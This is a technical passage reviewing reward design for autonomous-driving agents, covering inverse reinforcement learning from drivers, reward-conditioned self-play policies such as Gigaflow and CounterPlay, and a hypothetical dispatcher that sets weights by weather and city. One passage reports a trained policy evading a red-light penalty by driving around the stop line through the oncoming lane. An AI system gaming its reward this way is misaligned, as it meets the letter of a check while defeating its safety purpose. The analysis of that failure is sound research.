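The expert's curriculum (a planned sequence of practice conditions) raised success in dense traffic by 15 points, so OGR's rewards alone can't explain its larger lead over standard training. OGR's repeated selection from five candidates probably helped too. Training an agent with the expert's reward under OGR's curriculum and selection process would show how much the generated rewards added.

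Peng and colleagues also applied OGR to merging and to junctions without traffic lights, changing only the description of the task. In dense traffic, the agents completed 94% of merges and 90% of left turns. This method is close to generating a reward for each road type on request. However, the researchers did not test whether the overtaking reward would have worked equally well for merging.

None of these three systems changes its reward while the finished agent drives. AutoReward revises the reward after a full training run, and the other two revise it between stages of training. Peng and colleagues also mention LORD and VLM-RL, in which a model calculates rewards in real time to train an agent. They warn that calling the model this often can be slow and expensive.

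They also point out that large models respond too slowly for many driving decisions. Speed would matter less for adapting to region or weather, because a model could take several seconds to read a description of the road and set a planner's weights before a long drive in the rain. The weights would have to be checked for errors, since a misplaced decimal point in the collision weight could affect the whole drive.

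### Several explanations for the same driving

Ambiguity affects every method that learns from human driving. In the braking example, moderate braking has the lowest cost whenever the ratio of the delay weight to the discomfort weight is between 0.5 and 2. One driver's ratio could be almost four times another's, and both would still brake the same way.

The maximum-entropy method narrows this range using how often drivers choose the other options. If a driver brakes moderately in 60% of cases and uses each of the other options in 20%, both weights are about 1.1. If the shares are 60% moderate, 30% late and 10% early, the weights are about 1.4 for delay and 1.1 for discomfort. The method assumes that people choose lower-reward options less often in exactly the way the formula specifies, so a driver who sometimes brakes late through inattention will appear to be in more of a hurry than they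 are.

Changing the weights with the situation makes the problem worse, because each set of weights is learned from fewer demonstrations. It can also hide a missing feature. In the earlier model of speed and crash risk, a driver with fixed goals slows down when friction halves. If the reward has a term for speed squared but no information about friction, the weight on that term has to double to fit the slowdown. From the network's weights, it would look as if people care more about safety in the rain, when only the road had changed.

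Differences between drivers can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that separate rewards for individual drivers reproduced their driving better than one shared reward. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that a single reward can't represent a mixed group of people. In artificial data with two groups of preferences, the average prediction error fell from 5.6 centimetres with one reward to 1.0 with two clusters, and to 0.3 when they used the reward inferred from the most similar recorded example.

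The method was also applied to 270 recorded drives through roundabouts in Germany and the United States. In a pooled dataset like this, a cautious style might reflect the person, the country or the roundabout. Similarly, if mostly cautious people drive in snow, a network that receives only the weather will attribute their caution to the snow. Recording the same people in several contexts would help to separate each driver's style from the effect of the context.

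### Local habits and rare conditions

Training a reward to match the features of human driving also copies drivers' habits. If the gap to the vehicle ahead is one of those features, training on drivers like those in Hjelkrem's Norwegian data will push the planner towards the same short gap. Separate weights for each region could reproduce local tailgating more closely than a single set learned from many places.

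The planner in *Driving with Style* offers some protection, because the path it selects must meet fixed constraints whatever the learned weights are. A designer could add a minimum gap as another constraint. This works for habits that someone has recognised as dangerous and written a constraint against, but other habits remain in the weights.

Rare conditions are harder to learn because they provide few demonstrations. The four Hamburg test segments contain 860 planning cycles. If snow made up 1% of a dataset that size, there would be only about nine cycles from which to learn 15 weights. Ordinary training would also give those cycles little influence on the network. Peng and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning needs large, high-quality datasets and that the rewards it learns often generalise poorly.

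Rosbach and colleagues discard planning cycles in which none of the planner's candidate paths is close enough to the path the human drove. If the planner can't represent a skid, this filter could remove the most informative recordings, which show how people respond when a car starts to slide. Collecting more snow data would not solve this unless the planner's model of the car also improved.

### Unstable weights

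Small errors in the predicted weights can change the car's behaviour abruptly. In the braking example, moderate braking is best if the delay weight is 1.9 times the discomfort weight, but late, hard braking is best at 2.1 times. If the prediction fluctuates between these values, the planner may keep switching between the two braking plans as the car approaches the traffic light.

Rosbach and colleagues reduce such fluctuations by averaging the network's recent predictions. Like switching rules that wait for a condition to persist, averaging delays the response when the situation really changes. A long averaging window would suit changes in weather but not the approach to a sharp curve.

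A designer could use different averages for the two purposes, or limit how far each weight may move from a fixed default. Limits would also reduce the harm from bad predictions in situations unlike any in the network's training data. The designer would need to test the limits with the planner, because a 10% change in one weight may have no effect on most roads but change the chosen path on another.

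## One policy trained under many reward weights

Reward conditioning trains a single policy under many sets of reward weights and gives it the current set as an input. As with a planner, an operator can then change how the car drives by changing a few numbers, without retraining.

### How reward conditioning works

The method has four steps:

1. At the start of each simulated drive, draw a list of weights c = (c₁, c₂, …) at random for every car.
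2. Score each car with its own weights, r = c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + …, where R₁, R₂ and so on are the reward terms.
3. Give the policy these weights together with the car's observations.
4. After training, fix the weights at the values the operator wants.

Suppose running a red light saves time worth 0.3, and the penalty varies uniformly between 0 and 1. A policy that receives the penalty as an input learns to run the light when the penalty is below 0.3 and to wait otherwise. A policy without that input learns to wait every time, because the average penalty is 0.5. The first policy is trained on a single reward with context among its inputs, but here the context is the reward weights rather than a description of the place or weather.

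Researchers usually combine this with self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in the simulation. The random weights then also produce varied traffic, because some copies do little to avoid a collision and others put avoiding one ahead of almost everything else. Each copy receives only its own weights, so it has to respond to other cars without information about theirs.

### Gigaflow

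The later systems in this section all build on Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train one policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or about 9,500 years. Training took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The same network controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

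Reaching a waypoint or the final goal earns 1. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues count 12 conditioned reward parameters, but they give sampling ranges for only these ten and hold the rest constant:

| Parameter | Range in training | Setting for the long safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, before adding 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line at red | 0 to 1 | 1 |
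| Penalty for strong acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight on following the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Extra weight on direction at higher speed | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Weight on staying near the lane centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Preferred offset from the lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty for reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Distance at which a goal counts as reached | 2 to 12 m | 10 m |

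With the settings in the last column, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers cover about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures aren't comparable because, in the simulated test, all 50 cars in each world used the same careful weights, the researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, and each car treated vehicles as slightly larger than they were.

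The policy also did well on benchmarks it had not trained on. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, which is based on recorded drives in four cities, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On one set of CARLA routes it scored 99, compared with 92 for a hand-written expert driver. The two benchmarks score driving differently. For example, CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't list the weights they used on the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether they used the same ones for all of them.

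To test the weights' effects, they drew 200 random sets of weights, ran the policy with each set in nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred offset from the lane centre explained the most variation in the paths, followed by the goal distance, lane-centring, comfort and the two lane-direction weights. The collision penalty was not among these six, perhaps because few of the scenes required a trade-off between making progress and avoiding a crash. Still, an operator who raises the collision penalty before a storm may see little change in how the car drives.

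Even the largest collision penalty in the range is low by the standards of the audits. At 10 m/s it is 4, equal to the reward for four waypoints, which the simulator usually places 20 to 200 metres apart. Less than a kilometre of driving therefore offsets a crash, yet the trained policy hardly ever crashed, probably because avoiding a visible car takes very little time. A policy would lose much more time by slowing down all day for an obstacle that rarely appears, and the size of the penalty would matter in that case.

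### Cameras, other drivers and failed drives

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to policies that drive from camera images. A teacher policy, which received the exact positions of other road users, trained for 25 billion steps. A camera-based student then learned from the teacher's planned paths for 150 million steps. Both received the same random reward weights, because a path that suits a hurried driver would be the wrong example for a cautious one.

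On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real scenes, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. In the hardest scenes, where other cars drive aggressively, the student scored 21.6 and the other network 32.5. The student tended to yield to these cars and get stuck, while the other network drove fast enough to escape them. Across the whole test, the student's average collision speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the other network. Reward weights are supposed to control this balance between caution and progress, but the main comparison doesn't vary them.

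In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without a teacher, directly from simple rendered camera views. Training lasted 50 billion steps, or about 35 million kilometres. At the start of each episode, the simulator resamples most of the reward weights, along with multipliers that change how strongly a car responds to its controls. After training on artificial maps, the policy drove on road layouts from Waymo's recordings and outperformed policies that received exact positions.

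In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used conditioning to build the benchmark BehaviorBench. They trained a policy with ten sampled weights, fixed those weights at aggressive, normal and cautious settings, and let it control the surrounding traffic. They then tested a separate self-play policy without conditioning in 1,000 scenes with many interactions. It scored 58.4 out of 100 among aggressive drivers, 54.1 among normal ones and 44.3 among cautious ones, with only the weights of the surrounding traffic changed. Cautious traffic may have been harder because hesitant cars block the way, and a planner that doesn't reach its goal scores zero.

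The same unconditioned policy scored 59.5 among cars driven by the same kind of policy but 38.8 among replayed recordings of real traffic. Part of the drop may occur because the recorded cars don't react to the car being tested. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that policies trained purely by self-play overfit to their training partners. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the related concern that such policies can diverge from human conventions and fail to coordinate safely with people. An operator moving to a new city would face this problem whatever reward weights it chose.

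*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether different weights lead to different outcomes. The study started with a conditioned policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps. Most of the policy's remaining failures were timeouts, for instance when it kept waiting for a gap. The method restarts a failed drive from an earlier moment with different weights.

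It chooses where to start the retry using the policy's running estimate of how well the drive will go. If the estimate peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2 at the failure, a halfway setting gives a threshold of 0.5, and the retry starts from the last stored moment when the estimate was at least 0.5. From there, the simulator runs the drive under the original weights and under five profiles from cautious to aggressive. All runs share the same random draws, so differences between them are less likely to come from luck.

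Each profile scores driving differently, so Wei and colleagues rank all runs by the same criteria: whether the car arrived without a crash, how many other vehicles crashed or left the road, and how early the car arrived. They accept a retry only if it completes the task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident. The retry must then succeed again with fresh random draws.

Successful retries show that changing the reward weights partway through a drive can rescue it. Wei and colleagues then train the policy to imitate what it did under the other profile while keeping its single deployment setting, so the finished system doesn't switch weights. With 1 billion extra steps, including all the retries, the policy reached the best scores on BehaviorBench in all eight kinds of traffic. Neither more self-play nor a permanently more aggressive setting achieved the same balance of completed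 drives and safety. The policy needed to be assertive at particular moments, and it could learn to recognise them without a change of reward weights.

### From a weather report to a weight vector

None of these systems includes a dispatcher that chooses weights for a trip, but one would be easy to build. Suppose an operator has trained a policy on the target-speed reward with four conditioned numbers. All the values here are invented:

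| Trip | Target speed | Collision penalty | Jerk weight | Penalty for turning right on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range in training | 40 to 100 km/h | 10 to 200,000 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0 to 20 |
| Home city, dry | 80 km/h | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Home city, heavy rain | 65 km/h | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New city that bans the turn, dry | 80 km/h | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| New city that bans the turn, heavy rain | 65 km/h | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

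The dispatcher looks up the city's rules and the forecast and sends the matching row to the car. This works in the new city if the training reward had a term for right turns on red, if the policy learned to wait during drives with a high penalty, and if local drivers behave enough like the simulated traffic.

Rain is harder, and the result depends on which number the dispatcher changes. Take the 60-metre example again, with an obstacle once in 100 hours:

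| Training roads | Dispatcher's change when it rains | Speed in rain | When the obstacle appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry only | Collision penalty from 10,000 to 150,000 | 80 km/h | Hits it at 51 km/h |
| Dry only | Target speed from 80 to 65 km/h | 65 km/h | Stops if it brakes hard at once |
| Half wet, grip hidden from the policy | Collision penalty from 10,000 to 150,000 | 65 km/h | Stops just in time |
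| Half wet, grip given to the policy | None, with the penalty always at 150,000 | 65 km/h | Stops just in time |

In the first row, the higher penalty has no effect. On the dry roads where the policy trained, a car at 80 km/h can always stop within 60 metres, so slowing down does not prevent crashes, however high the penalty. A weight on an outcome changes behaviour only if the policy has learned which actions lead to that outcome. The target speed in the second row works better because it acts on behaviour directly, but it is not reliable. A car at 65 km/h needs only 39 metres to stop on a dry road, and a policy trained on that distance may brake too late on a wet one.

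The policy in the third row has no input that distinguishes wet roads from dry ones, so it uses one speed for both. If the road is wet half the time, a penalty above about 132,000 makes that speed 65 km/h. The dispatcher can use this to slow the car in rain by raising the penalty, but the penalty then signals rain instead of measuring how bad a crash is. If the policy receives the road's grip as an input, as in the last row, it doesn't need that signal, and one penalty works in all weather.

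### No vector for weather, region or road type

Gigaflow and its successors don't tie their reward weights to region, weather or road type. The weights represent driving styles, and the simulators draw them without regard to where the car is. The policies adapt to their surroundings only through their observations.

The policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues needs no separate weight for left-hand traffic because it observes the direction of the lanes. They trained it on randomly reflected maps, and reflecting a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. One of nuPlan's four cities is Singapore, where people drive on the left, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report scores by city, so it is unclear how well the policy drove there.

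The simulators leave out most of the effects of weather on driving. In Gigaflow, cars can always brake at up to 5 m/s², but a road with a friction coefficient of 0.28, the value given earlier for snow, allows only about 2.7 m/s². Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified scenes can't represent weather or lighting.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, come closest to modelling grip. They are preparing a policy for a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and trained it on a detailed map of the city. Their simulator draws a friction value between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle and hides it from the policy. The lowest value is well above 0.4, the figure given earlier for rain, so the range covers only differences between dry roads.

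Gigaflow could supply such information through the vehicle limits that each policy receives alongside the reward weights. These limits include a top speed drawn from 48 to 108 km/h. A designer could add a braking limit and sample it down to values typical of icy roads. In rain, the policy would then receive a lower braking limit for the car and road, with the reward weights unchanged. A dispatcher could also lower the top speed directly.

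### Missing terms

A weight can only scale a term that the reward already has. Sisask and colleagues' map of Tartu uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield sign, and the reward had no penalty for crossing one. In CARLA, where stop signs require a stop, the policy ran many of them. The researchers watched 117 violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, the policy stopped to yield, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation.

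This is similar to moving a car to a city where a road marking has a different legal meaning. No choice of weights could have corrected the behaviour, because none applied to stop signs. The operator would have to add a reward term for stop signs and retrain the policy.

A reward function can also include a term that measures the wrong thing. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy with the red-light penalty at its maximum, and it still committed many violations. They inspected 110 of these and attributed about 84% to a difference in definitions, since CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction. In the other 16%, the policy avoided the simulator's penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, so a larger penalty would have increased the incentive to take that detour.

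Different types of road user may also need different reward terms. In Gigaflow, pedestrians and cars share a reward formula and a motion model, and differ only in their conditioning. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics, rewards and ways of choosing goals.

### Choosing weights within the sampled range

After a policy has been trained under many sets of weights, someone still has to choose which set to use on the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose cautious settings by hand for their long test. Sisask and colleagues set nearly every weight to its maximum, which is not quite the same as maximizing safety, because a high comfort penalty discourages hard braking as well as careless driving.

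Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also suggest tuning the weights until the policy drives like an "ideal logged driver". An operator could do this separately for each city with local recordings. Fitting about ten weights would need far less data than training a policy, but it would have the same problems as inferring rewards from drivers, such as copying local tailgating.

The chosen weights should also be close to those the policy trained on. Training gives no evidence of how it will respond to weights outside the sampled ranges, and some combinations within those ranges are very rare. In Gigaflow's long test, five of the weights were at the top of their ranges. If the simulator drew them independently in training, one car in 100,000 had all five in the top tenth, or about five weeks of the 9,500 years. The low crash rate suggests that the policy had learned enough from similar combinations.

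Sisask and colleagues used much less training experience. Their transformer, which transferred better than their other model, trained on 57 years of driving. By the same calculation, it spent about ten minutes with the six main weights all in the top tenth of their ranges, yet they tested it with all six at the maximum. It scored between 17 and 29 on three sets of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The rarity of the test setting may have contributed to this gap, but the network was also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps. Sampling more drives near the intended setting would be an easy way to check whether rarity mattered.

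### When conditions change during the drive

If a dispatcher picks the dry row of its table and rain starts ten minutes later, the car keeps aiming for 80 km/h until the dispatcher sends new weights. The dispatcher can do this at any time because the weights are an ordinary input. The Gigaflow policy has no memory, so switching weights is the same as starting a new drive from the current position and speed. Wei and colleagues' policy has a memory, and their retries kept what it had stored under the old weights. Some retries succeeded, which is modest evidence that a policy with memory can handle a switch.

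Gigaflow and its successors draw new weights only at the start of each training drive, so their policies learn to act as if the current weights will last for the rest of the drive and can't prepare for a change. A car approaching a storm may therefore reach the wet road too fast, as it might when switching between two separate rewards. The operator could use the forecast for the road ahead to send the new weights early, or train the policy with weights that change partway through a drive and tell it when the next change is due.
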